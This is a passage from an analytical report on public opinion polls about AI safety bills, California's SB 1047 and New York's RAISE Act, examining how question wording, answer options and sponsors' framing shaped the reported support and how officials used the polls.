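Answer options matter much more among the polls that agree with one another. AIPI's July poll shows the lowest support of the three two-sided polls, but the highest support among people with a view. Between July and early August, the undecided share fell from 22 percent to about 10, too large a drop to be chance, and both support and opposition grew. A month of publicity may have helped people make up their minds. Or AIPI may have changed the answer options or drawn a different mix of respondents, although it mentioned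 no change in its August release. Either way, AIPI could truthfully report higher support even though the balance of opinion had, if anything, shifted slightly towards opponents.

The question about Newsom's decision shows how much the gap can depend on whether unsure respondents are counted. YouGov reported that 80 percent wanted him to sign, while AIPI's July poll found 52 percent, with 34 percent not sure. Leaving out the unsure raises AIPI's figure to 79 percent and cuts the gap from 28 points to one. However, one sample was national and the other Californian, and YouGov's respondents were not shown any drawbacks.

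Removing unsure respondents assumes that they would split like everyone else if pressed, and YouGov's results cast doubt on that. On the bill itself, 10 percent were unsure. When YouGov withdrew the "not sure" option for the question on signing, the favourable share rose by two points and the unfavourable share by eight. If people with a view kept it, four in five of the unsure opposed the bill. Had AIPI's unsure Californians done the same in July, 59 percent would have wanted Newsom to sign, not 79. People who have no opinion on a new law may well prefer to leave things as they are.

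Survey researchers settled much of this decades ago by giving randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected the classic results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they added a middle option, the share choosing it typically rose by 10 to 20 points, and adding an explicit "no opinion" option had an effect of about the same size. The balance between the two sides usually stayed much the same, which is the best support for comparing polls by support among people with a view. The exceptions are a reason for caution in cases like YouGov's.

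### What the description did

Chance and differences in answer options leave roughly 30 points of the August gap unexplained. Most of that remainder comes from what respondents read before they answered, including the Chamber's preamble praising the AI industry.

The sponsors' wording also moved opinion, in the other direction, but by less than the Chamber's when measured by the ratio of supporters to opponents. This ratio is a better measure than percentage points here because it has no upper limit, whereas support that already stands at 72 percent has little room to rise. The ratio was 6.5 to 1 in the YouGov poll, 2.6 to 1 in AIPI's early August poll and 0.6 to 1 in the Chamber's. Compared with AIPI's two-sided question, the sponsors' description multiplied the ratio by 2.5, and the Chamber's divided it by more than 4.

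That comparison treats AIPI's question as neutral, which makes the sponsors' distortion look too small if the question leans towards the bill. The two camps would have distorted opinion equally if a perfectly fair question had produced a ratio of about 2 to 1, or 67 percent support among people with a view. The joint poll by AIPI and Ball came close to this when it asked which side's arguments respondents agreed with, and 54 percent chose the supporters' and 28 percent the opponents'. So the charge that the Chamber distorted opinion more than the sponsors did is plausible, but unlike the charge that it described the bill less accurately, it depends on what result a fair question would have produced.

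Earlier experiments found wording effects of similar size. In one from 1940, 54 percent of Americans with an opinion would "forbid" speeches against democracy, while 75 percent would "not allow" them. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found the difference. They also found that adding "or do you oppose it?" to a question changed little, but adding a reason to oppose moved answers towards opposition, often by something like ten points. Among people with a view, the sponsors' national poll and the joint poll differ by 16 points, a little more than one would expect from the missing counterargument.

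People will also give opinions on laws that don't exist. George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Most of these answers disappeared when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion. Every pollster described SB 1047, so respondents were at least reacting to a real proposal. But few could have had a settled view of it, and none of the published questionnaires opened by asking whether people had heard of the bill.

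In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested how people respond to competing arguments about limits on urban growth or a hate group's right to hold a rally. A strong argument moved opinion when heard alone, but two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out. A weak argument set against a strong one sometimes backfired. This suggests that a two-sided poll question is balanced only if both arguments are strong, which is consistent with the rise in the opponents' share after Ball helped write their case.

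In experiments on AI itself, short texts have had smaller effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) compared a one-sentence description of AI as "social progress" with a "Pandora's box" sentence about its dangers. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence and 55 percent after the frightening one. Images of robots and menacing film characters made no difference on their own. The pollsters on SB 1047 used much longer texts and asked about a specific law instead of a whole technology.

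Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on 2,142 Americans in a preregistered experiment. Respondents who read that AI helps the environment became less supportive of regulating it. The subject is far from catastrophic harm, but the Chamber's survey would have triggered the same mechanism by telling respondents about AI's investment and jobs before asking about a bill to regulate the industry.

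AIPI has since published its own test of wording on AI regulation. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide eight questions about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. AIPI takes this as proof that support "persists across question framings", and a majority did back oversight every time. But the questions also covered different policies, so the 19-point spread combines the effects of wording and substance. The 78 percent result has a further problem because the alternative was to leave all responsibility with users who break the law, a position that the main lobbies against SB 1047 did not take.

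A pair of questions about data centres in the same survey makes a cleaner comparison, because the wording of one option stayed the same:

- Against data centres with no AI rules, 57 percent chose a local ban and 21 percent chose the data centres.
- Against data centres with AI safety standards, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose the data centres.

Among people with a view, the share choosing the ban fell from 73 percent to 45 percent between the two questions, although the ban was worded identically in both. When a poll offers only two options, the result depends as much on the second as on the first. AIPI used random split samples for several topics but does not specify whether this was one of them. If the same people answered both questions, the first may have influenced their answers to the second.

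### Washington or the states

Both camps also claimed public support for their positions on who should regulate AI. Rosenblatt reported for the Chamber that Californians preferred the federal government by two to one. AIPI reported that Californians wanted their state to take the lead, by 57 percent to 16 in July and by 47 to 34 in the joint poll.

The July result is not really about Washington, because the alternative to California leading was California avoiding harsh rules. A voter who wanted Congress to write strict rules had no option that fitted. The other questions did set one level of government against another:

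| Poll | The choice | Federal | State | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 (California) | Which level is best placed to set AI safety policy | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Joint poll, September 2024 (California) | Federal government only, or California first if Congress does not act | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 (national) | Which should take the lead | 52% | 15% | 33% |
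| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (national) | Bar states from regulating, or let them | 16% | 70% | 14% |

The third row comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center that uses a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random. The survey was not designed to promote a bill, and its question included no arguments. Respondents who took a side favoured having the federal government lead by more than three to one.

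The Chamber's finding that people prefer federal rules is better supported than its finding on the bill, because that preference is common even among respondents who haven't just read about state bureaucrats. But it is a mistake to infer that people who want Washington to lead also want California to do nothing in the meantime. In AIPI's 2026 survey, half of respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar them. Someone in the first group could honestly answer "federal" to the Chamber and "California" to Colson and Ball.

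The joint poll shows something similar. Only 25 percent opposed SB 1047, so at least 9 percent of respondents wanted federal regulation alone but did not oppose the state bill. The question was also more critical of both options than the Chamber's. It made California's role depend on Congress failing to act, which favors the state option, and warned of a confusing patchwork of state laws, which favors the federal one.

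The widest gap on this subject appeared in early 2026. The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, found that 62 percent of American voters thought states "should be free to regulate" the use of AI in businesses and at home. In Annenberg's survey, 15 percent wanted states to take the lead. The 47-point difference is ten points larger than the one between the two August polls on SB 1047. It can arise without a misleading claim, because a voter can think states should be free to regulate AI and still not want them to take the lead. The institute's wording also appeals to freedom, so respondents have to oppose freedom to disagree.

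### Two benchmarks from outside the campaign

The university poll is the nearest thing to a neutral check on SB 1047. It found 57 percent support, close to AIPI's 59 in July and the joint poll's 62, far below the sponsors' figures and twice the Chamber's. But its 15 percent opposition is the lowest of any California poll that published an opposition figure, and ten points below the joint poll's. Sampling does not explain the low opposition. The release does not print the question, but it summarises the bill as requiring developers "to adopt safety measures". If respondents read a similar description that mentioned no drawbacks, low opposition would be unsurprising. The poll is therefore better evidence for AIPI's level of support than for the balance of opinion.

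A year later, the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,601 California adults about AI in general. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, did not campaign for or against the bills, although its scholars contributed to the expert report on which SB 53 drew. YouGov interviewed the respondents in English and Spanish between June 27 and July 24, 2025, and the margin of error was 3.4 points.

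In that survey, 77 percent agreed that the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they will prevent harm. The Binder poll had found 77 percent support for SB 1047 in May 2024, and YouGov had found 78 percent nationally. Carnegie had no bill to defend, but it got nearly the same result as the sponsors with a similar question, one that described a safety duty and no costs. This shows that the sponsors did not invent the support, and it makes it less likely that their examples of disaster produced most of it, since Carnegie's statement named none. Carnegie's agree-or-disagree format may have made up for the missing examples, though, because respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, another pattern that Schuman and Presser documented.

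Asked which AI risks worried them most, 72 percent of Californians surveyed chose intrusions on privacy, 65 percent spam and fraud, and 56 percent loss of human control over AI. Only 38 percent chose help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which supporters of SB 1047 put near the top of every description of the bill. Klaus and colleagues caution that low awareness may explain that figure. Either way, voters who had not been given a description mentioning catastrophic risks would often have judged an "AI safety bill" by privacy and fraud, which SB 1047 did not address.

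The Chamber's assumptions are also poorly supported. Half of Californians expected AI to make the job market in their area worse within three years, and 27 percent thought it would improve the state's economy. The Chamber had told its respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, which most of them had not heard before and probably did not believe. In Carnegie's poll, 25 percent said AI was "very important" to the state's growth and competitiveness, while 42 percent in the Chamber's poll had said it was "very important" for California to lead. The questions and dates differ, but the Chamber's preamble may explain part of the gap.

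When Klaus and colleagues asked about the trade-off directly, 53 percent strongly agreed that safety should take priority over innovation and 3 percent strongly disagreed. Opponents of SB 1047 could reply that the bill would have added too little safety to justify the innovation lost. That was the main dispute over the bill, and agreement with the statement doesn't show which side people took. Support was also lower for a part of the bill that needed public money or administration. In Carnegie's survey, 45 percent favoured a public computing cluster, with Republicans leaning against, compared with 54 percent in AIPI's July poll.

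### What the polls cannot separate

Any two of these polls differ in several ways at once. The YouGov and joint polls took place within days of each other in September, but one was national and one-sided, while the other was Californian and two-sided. The two August polls differed in description, preamble, answer options, polling firm and weighting. The some 30 points of the August gap attributed to wording are what the other explanations cannot plausibly account for, and they include the effect of question order.

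Polls can also differ because opinion changes between them. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, four months apart. Opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent. Opinion on a specific AI question can therefore shift by 12 points in four months. A shift that size could affect comparisons between polls from May and September 2024, but it cannot explain a 37-point difference between polls taken four days apart.

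Pollsters can make their results depend less on the wording of a single question. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults about AI policies that summer. Its questionnaire took about 20 minutes and gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy. Pollsters can also ask for general opinions first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in several countries, asked people how far they agreed that AI needs regulation before showing them the experimental material, which gives a baseline that the material cannot have influenced.

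Measuring the wording effect would have required randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, which would not have been expensive. A survey of 1,000 Californians could have given a quarter of them the sponsors' description, a quarter AIPI's, a quarter the Chamber's and a quarter only the bill's name, all with the same answer options. With 250 people in each group, chance would separate any two by up to about 9 points, or 12 if weighting halved the effective sample, so gaps as large as August's would have been clear. Colson and Ball were best placed to do this in September, since they had already agreed on one version. Adding the others would have made their main result somewhat less precise but required no extra interviews.

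## The New York polls on the RAISE Act and on technology

Only one poll on New York's RAISE Act seems to be public, and it came from the bill's supporters. In May 2025 Beacon Research, a firm that has long polled for Democrats and labour unions, found 84 percent of registered voters in favour and 8 percent against. Opponents spent heavily on lobbying and advertising but appear to have published no poll on the bill. The industry's surveys of New Yorkers were about technology in general.

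### The Beacon poll

Matthew Shelter, the head of Beacon, published *New Poll* (2025) on June 9 in Empire Report, a news site about New York politics. Beacon had interviewed 1,002 voters online between May 15 and 20. The results came out almost three weeks later, three days before the legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12.

Empire Report labelled the article "sponsored content", which means somebody paid to place it. Shelter doesn't say who paid or who commissioned the survey, and neither the client's name nor the questionnaire seems to be public. He urges legislators to act, so the client very probably supported the bill. But readers couldn't tell whether the client was, for example, a local parents' group or a national organisation that had helped to draft the bill, and they might trust a poll for the parents' group more.

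Shelter's biography mentions long-standing work for the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, whose votes the bill needed. That made him a persuasive messenger, but it also gave him a reason not to embarrass himself in front of regular clients.

A client can time a poll for effect and still publish the detailed results. The poll of Massachusetts voters that MassINC Polling Group conducted for Anthropic in July 2026 also came out three days before a scheduled debate (GBH, *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate*, 2026), but MassINC posted the toplines and full crosstabs with its announcement.

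Of the New Yorkers who took a side, 91 percent supported the RAISE Act. The equivalent figure in YouGov's national poll for the sponsors of SB 1047 was 87 percent. Shelter gives a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points, a term some pollsters use for online panels instead of "margin of error". The two can be read in much the same way.

Beacon also asked whether the law would make families safer. Sixty percent thought so and 9 percent did not. At least 24 percent of the sample therefore supported the bill without saying that it would make families safer. Some may have cared about other effects, such as holding companies to account. Others may have supported the bill just because it had "safety" in its name.

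### What Beacon probably asked

Shelter describes the bill in two sentences that follow, almost step by step, the text Binder and YouGov had used for SB 1047. In its description, companies developing the most advanced AI systems would have to test them before release for catastrophic risks such as damage to the power grid, and a company that found a serious threat would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. The version that Economic Security Project Action printed has the same sequence and also uses the word "reasonable". The examples differ, since Shelter drops biological weapons and the financial system and adds "automated criminal activity".

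This resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that Beacon's respondents heard something close to the Californian description. The article may paraphrase the question loosely, and the firm may have read out more than Shelter repeats. If the question did leave out biological weapons, Beacon got a higher figure than YouGov without the most frightening example.

*Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, a petition on the commercial site Care2, copies Shelter's description of the bill nearly word for word. It then claims that 84 percent of New Yorkers support "the bill's goals", which is narrower than Shelter's claim and easier to defend. The letter that signatories send to Hochul instead describes the bill as a duty to publish and follow safety protocols and to report major incidents.

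That letter is closer to what the legislature passed. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) lists published protocols and risk evaluations, disclosure of serious incidents, and civil penalties. It also gives the threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Shelter omits. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, amendments before the vote removed two of the bill's four main duties and left the safety plan and the incident reports, neither of which Shelter mentions.

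Like the Californian description, his account also leaves out the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

A question limited to the aims of the RAISE Act could hardly separate its supporters from its opponents, and some of the bill's strongest critics might have counted towards the 84 percent. The trade associations that wrote to legislative leaders against the bill in May 2025 said they shared the goal of safe and fair AI. After Hochul signed the final version, American Innovators Network, which had campaigned for a veto, said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it shared the law's "intent" on transparency.

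Beacon has found similarly broad agreement on car insurance. In a survey of 1,004 registered voters, 86 percent backed Hochul's reform plan, including more than 80 percent in each party group. The plan would limit payouts to some injured drivers, but amNewYork's *86% of voters back Hochul plan to cut car insurance rates* introduces it as a way to fight fraud and lower premiums. Two polls don't establish a pattern, but they make it plausible that support reaches the mid-eighties when voters hear a sympathetic aim and little else.

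Most New Yorkers would probably still have supported the RAISE Act if the poll question had included arguments from both sides. If New Yorkers resemble Californians, support would have fallen to somewhere in the sixties, assuming the same 16-point gap that separated the one-sided and two-sided polls on SB 1047 in September 2024.

### Whether the published breakdowns add up

Shelter reports support of 90 percent among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. Whether these figures can average 84 percent depends on the racial make-up of the electorate. Marist Poll (2025), a university polling centre, gives that make-up for New York's registered voters in April 2025.

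| Group | Share of registered voters | Support in Beacon's poll | Points contributed to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 90% | 54.0 |
| Black | 13% | 97% | 12.6 |
| Latino | 15% | 79% | 11.9 |
| Everyone else | 12% | not published | 5.5 (needed to reach 84) |

To supply the missing 5.5 points, the remaining 12 percent of voters, many of them Asian American, would have to support the bill at a rate of about 46 percent. Rounding in the published figures could raise that to about 54 percent at most, still some 25 points below the least favourable of the other groups. The race figures can therefore average 84 percent only if this fourth group, which Shelter never mentions, supported the bill far less than the other three groups. If the sample had contained only those three groups, more than half of it would have had to be Hispanic.

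The article more likely contains an error. If it swapped the white and Hispanic figures, so that white support was actually 79 percent and Hispanic support 90 percent, support in the fourth group would have to be 87 percent, which is plausible. This is a guess that only Beacon's crosstabs could confirm.

The regional figures do not have this problem. Support was 87 percent in New York City, 82 percent in the suburbs and 83 percent upstate. Siena Research Institute (2026), an independent polling centre, puts 43 percent of the state's residents in the city, 21 percent in the suburbs and 36 percent upstate. Weighted by those shares, Beacon's figures average between 84 and 85 percent.

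The party breakdown fits the total less well. Beacon found 87 percent of Democrats, 82 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of unaffiliated voters in favour. Weighted by Siena's registration figures, which are 47 percent Democratic, 22 percent Republican and 29 percent independent or in a smaller party, these results average about 81 percent. For the total to reach 84, unaffiliated voters could have made up only around a tenth of Beacon's sample, or a sixth with generous rounding. Beacon may have interviewed too few of them or given them too little weight. The effect on the total is about three points, which is within the stated interval. Only the published figure for race looks plainly wrong.

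### What the industry offered instead

No industry poll on the RAISE Act appears to be public, though a lobby may have commissioned one and kept it private. The industry did pay for polling elsewhere. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), from a national association of technology executives, reported that 76 percent of American voters preferred a single national policy on AI development. As in the California polls, voters with that preference may also support a state law in the meantime.

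The closest industry surveys of New Yorkers came from Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies. In February 2024, a year before Gounardes and Bores introduced their bill, it hired HarrisX to ask about Empire AI, Hochul's plan for a publicly led computing centre for AI research in Buffalo. According to Tech:NYC's *New Poll* (2024), 67 percent of 1,008 registered voters supported the centre and 16 percent opposed it. The release, which also ran in Empire Report, omits the question wording and the centre's cost, so it has the same weakness as Beacon's article.

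The HarrisX poll's breakdowns are arithmetically consistent. Support was 73 percent in the city, 63 percent upstate and 62 percent in the downstate suburbs, which averages 67 percent with Siena's regional weights. The three published figures by race imply support of about 73 percent among voters outside those groups, close to the 71 percent among Latino voters. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points does not account for HarrisX's weighting.

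HarrisX later surveyed New York City residents for Tech:NYC and LinkNYC, the company that runs the city's public Wi-Fi kiosks. In Tech:NYC's *New Yorkers Are Bullish on Tech*, 78 percent thought technology companies had been good for the city, 76 percent supported policies to attract more of them and 64 percent expected AI to have a positive impact there. More than three quarters also favoured putting a Link5G pole in their own neighbourhood, a useful result for LinkNYC, which installs the poles. Tech:NYC concluded that politicians should invest in technology and did not mention the RAISE Act.

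The campaign against the bill relied on claims about jobs and startups. Eight organisations signed the trade associations' letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which cited no survey of voters. It cited Tech:NYC only for a count of more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, including 35 worth over a billion dollars. The letter called these firms examples of "the kind of innovation at risk" without showing how many would come near the bill's threshold. Its better arguments were that audits before release would slow development and that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model.

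The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors that includes Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned publicly against the RAISE Act. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported in June that the network planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that by October the network had spent more than that on digital advertising alone and had signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000. Its Google advertisements about the bill had appeared more than six million times and its Facebook advertisements about two million times, though the same person may have seen one repeatedly.

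The American Innovators Network warned on its website, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk, but put the number at "thousands" in an advertisement on X. The website gives no source for its figure. It also claims that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the $100 million threshold counts a company's spending over its whole life. Spending did accumulate across models, so a fast-growing developer could have crossed the threshold. But most startups build products on other companies' models and would never spend $100 million on computing to train their own.

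The website's warning that the law would cover models costing only $5 million to produce, if they were derived from a larger system, is also incomplete. According to Gounardes, the bill applied only to companies that had already passed $100 million, so a cheap derived model would not by itself have brought a small company under it.

These were essentially the arguments that the California Chamber of Commerce had used in its poll question on SB 1047 a year earlier. An industry poll in New York with similar wording might well have produced similar numbers. Nobody seems to have published a poll taken after the advertisements began, so it is unknown whether they changed anyone's mind. Beacon finished its interviews in May, before the network's main advertising push, and Transformer was still reporting in October that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill.

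### Approving of technology and wanting a safety law

A person can agree with both Tech:NYC's surveys and Beacon's, supporting the law while expecting AI to do good. In New York City, 87 percent of the voters Beacon polled supported the RAISE Act, and 64 percent of the residents HarrisX interviewed expected AI to do the city good. If both results are roughly right, and voters resemble other residents, at least 51 percent of the city's residents hold both opinions. Gounardes encouraged people to hold both by comparing the law to seatbelts and airbags, which people want because they intend to keep driving.

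The two opinions conflict only if the law would destroy much of what people like about AI, as its opponents believed it would. Tech:NYC did not ask respondents to choose between a safety rule and a new technology company. As far as Shelter's account shows, Beacon did not tell its respondents that they might face that choice.

In March 2026, three months after Hochul signed the act, Siena asked a more balanced question. It asked 810 people to weigh AI's good and bad effects "in all aspects of life", reaching some by phone and text and others through an online panel. In Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, 43 percent said the disadvantages were too great, 37 percent said the advantages outweighed them and 19 percent did not know. The margin of error is 3.6 points for each share and about 6.4 points for the gap between two answers, so the six-point difference may be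 due to chance.

The options are also slightly lopsided, because someone who thinks the drawbacks only narrowly outweigh the advantages might not call them "too great". Still, the question is useful to compare with Tech:NYC's. Among Siena's respondents in New York City, 45 percent thought the advantages were greater, far fewer than the 64 percent who had told HarrisX that they expected a positive impact. The surveys took place at different times, but people also give more favorable answers when a pollster doesn't ask them to consider the drawbacks.

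Setting Siena's groups beside Beacon's helps to show whether people backed the RAISE Act because they disliked AI:

| Group | AI's advantages outweigh (Siena, 2026) | Disadvantages too great (Siena, 2026) | Support the RAISE Act (Beacon, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 39% | 44% | 87% |
| Republicans | 46% | 31% | 82% |
| Independent or unaffiliated | 29% | 49% | 71% |
| New York City | 45% | 36% | 87% |
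| Suburbs | 38% | 46% | 82% |
| Upstate | 28% | 50% | 83% |

Hostility to AI does not seem to have driven support for the law. Independents and upstate voters were the most hostile to AI, yet independents supported the law least, and support was slightly lower upstate than in New York City. The comparison is rough, because the polls surveyed different people ten months apart and Siena's independents include members of small parties. But the results fit a simpler explanation, that most people want powerful products tested whether or not they like them.

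New Yorkers also attach conditions to other technologies. *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (Kengni, 2026) reported that voters across party lines ranked a pause on building data centres among their top priorities in Siena's June 2026 poll. A month later the Empire Center, an Albany think tank, published a survey in which a majority would allow data centres that took steps to prevent higher electricity prices. The survey, *Opinion Poll 2026 Energy* (Empire Center, 2026), also asked respondents to choose between cheaper energy, lower emissions, and cutting emissions only if prices did not rise. Forty-two percent chose the third option, and 24 percent chose each of the others. People tend to choose a conditional answer when a pollster provides one, and neither Beacon's nor Tech:NYC's published results include one.

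### The electoral claim and a Manhattan primary

Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for supporting the bill. In his Beacon poll, 64 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the RAISE Act, and 4 percent said less likely. When AIPI asked Californians about SB 1047 in July 2024, after they had read arguments from both sides, the figures were 38 and 16 percent. The 64 percent is hard to take literally, since it exceeds the 60 percent who thought the law would make families safer. Respondents were probably repeating their approval of the bill.

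A test of sorts came in June 2026, when Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made him its main target. Public First Action, partly funded by Anthropic, supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democratic legislator.

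Both camps had used polls to claim success. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* set out their figures alongside those of a rival candidate, George Conway:

| Who commissioned the poll | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway's campaign | 11% | not reported | 25% | not reported |

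The two AI groups' polls differed by 9 points on Bores and by 13 on Lasher, who won. By then Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million on advertisements against Bores, and his supporters had spent about $600,000. Public First presented its poll as proof that the attacks had failed. Without the questionnaires, readers can't tell whether either group first read respondents a description of the candidates, which could easily raise one candidate's support. Conway's campaign, which had no stake in the argument about AI, reported figures close to Leading the Future's.

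The result is weak evidence for or against Shelter's claim, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and a voter who wanted to reward support for the law could choose either him or Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher also favoured a moratorium on building data centres. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the industry attacked him, and that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was speaking for the losing side and offered no poll to support this. Leading the Future did not claim Bores's defeat as a victory for its position and said only that it would continue to back candidates who wanted a national framework.

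The voters were also Democrats in one part of Manhattan, while Beacon had sampled the whole state. A better test would be a general election in which one leading candidate supported a law like the RAISE Act, the other opposed it, and both made sure voters knew.

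## Whether legislators and governors treated the polls as evidence

In 2025 Shelter told New York's legislators that voters would reward them for backing the RAISE Act. Pollsters on both sides had made similar pitches in California the year before, and officials rarely responded in public. Advocates and lobbyists often quoted polls, and Wiener's office occasionally did, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without mentioning any.

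A politician can treat a poll as evidence that a bill is wise, though that makes sense only if voters know something useful about the subject. A poll can also be evidence of what constituents want, which matters to politicians who think they should follow their voters and to those who fear losing them. A politician who treats a poll as evidence in either way might change position because of it, and so has a reason to read the question. Others have already decided and need only the number, which they quote to make the other side look unpopular.

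### Evidence that a bill is wise

The polls on SB 1047 gave officials little evidence about whether the bill would work, because most respondents learned what was in it from the pollster. AIPI came closest to offering informed opinion when it claimed that tech workers were especially likely to support the bill. Wiener's office repeated the claim, but few of those respondents are likely to have worked on frontier models.

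Senator Scott Wiener relied on scientists and the companies' own promises when he argued for the bill on its merits. When the Assembly passed it, his office named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters and printed a statement in which Hinton called the bill's approach "very sensible". Before that vote, KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that Nancy Pelosi had written that many members of Congress thought the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", while Wiener argued that it only required laboratories to run safety tests they had repeatedly promised.

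Newsom gave an early sign of his views on September 17, 2024, at the software company Salesforce's annual conference. He said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, and distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Economic Security Project Action released its YouGov poll the next day.

In his veto message of September 29, much of which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reprinted, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", that is, measurements of what the models can do and how fast they are improving. He wrote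 that a California law might be justified, but that it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

YouGov found that 80 percent of voters nationally wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but a poll could not show whether a threshold of 10^26 operations picks out the dangerous models. Even a perfectly worded poll with a larger majority would not have addressed the reasons he gave in his veto message.

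Those reasons leave out voters' fair claim to a say in how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it. Measurements can help show how likely a harm is, but they don't settle that question. The polls did bear on it, if only crudely.

Newsom also avoided contradicting the majority in the sponsors' polls. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which was very similar to what the sponsors' pollsters had asked people to agree with. Their questions mostly measured support for the bill's aim, so Newsom could endorse that aim and still veto the bill.

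Newsom's stated reasons may not be the whole explanation. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein and colleagues found his veto message puzzling when they discussed it that week. Rozenshtein noted that Newsom seemed worried about innovation, yet faulted the bill for covering only the biggest models, which is an argument for regulating more of them. He thought the real motive might have been the bill's merits, or politics, given Newsom's national ambitions. None of the speakers mentioned polls, although one of them, Dean Ball, had co-written a poll on the bill less than three weeks earlier. If even close observers could not work out Newsom's motive from the message, the absence of polls from it is weak evidence of what he took into account.

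The same standard of evidence shaped SB 53. Newsom asked his working group for "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", a phrase that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted when promoting the new bill. At a committee hearing on the bill, Wiener began by reminding his colleagues of the veto and the group's work, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation that covers state government.

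The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote two long analyses of SB 53, for hearings in July and September 2025, and mentioned no poll in either. John Bennett, who prepared them, gave several pages to evidence about risk, including a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. He also cited researchers who altered an AI drug-design system to seek out toxic molecules, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. Bennett also described the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, in which early rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

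Polls could have contributed something here, because voters can say which of the two mistakes they would rather risk, even though they can't judge how strong the evidence is. A few pollsters have asked something close to that, including Carnegie in its question on safety and innovation. Bennett cited none of these polls. Carnegie's interviews ended after the July hearing, so only the September analysis could have included its results.

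According to the committee, the working group based its report on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling. The committee, the bill's sponsors and its opponents quoted passages from the report on subjects such as what tobacco and energy companies knew about the harm their products did. None of those passages mentions an opinion poll, but they are a small part of the report, and the rest may cite one. The group invited comments on its draft in March 2025, and some of those who replied doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. Such comments come from people with a stake in the rules, so they are useful on technical problems but a poor guide to public opinion.

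In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors also argued from expert warnings. In an August 2025 joint statement with Bores, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes (2025) pointed out that dozens of AI developers had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice, so they could hardly claim that similar rules were impossible to follow. The statement also quoted California's working group on the danger of waiting too long. The group's report, which resulted from Newsom's veto, thus helped the campaign for a law in another state, which none of the polls on California's bill seems to have done. When Hochul signed the act, the New York State Senate published another joint statement, which again cited expert reports and no poll.

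Hochul gave three reasons for the law, none of which depends on what voters told Beacon. She said it built on California's framework, gave the leading technology states a common benchmark, and filled a gap left by the federal government.

### Evidence of what voters want

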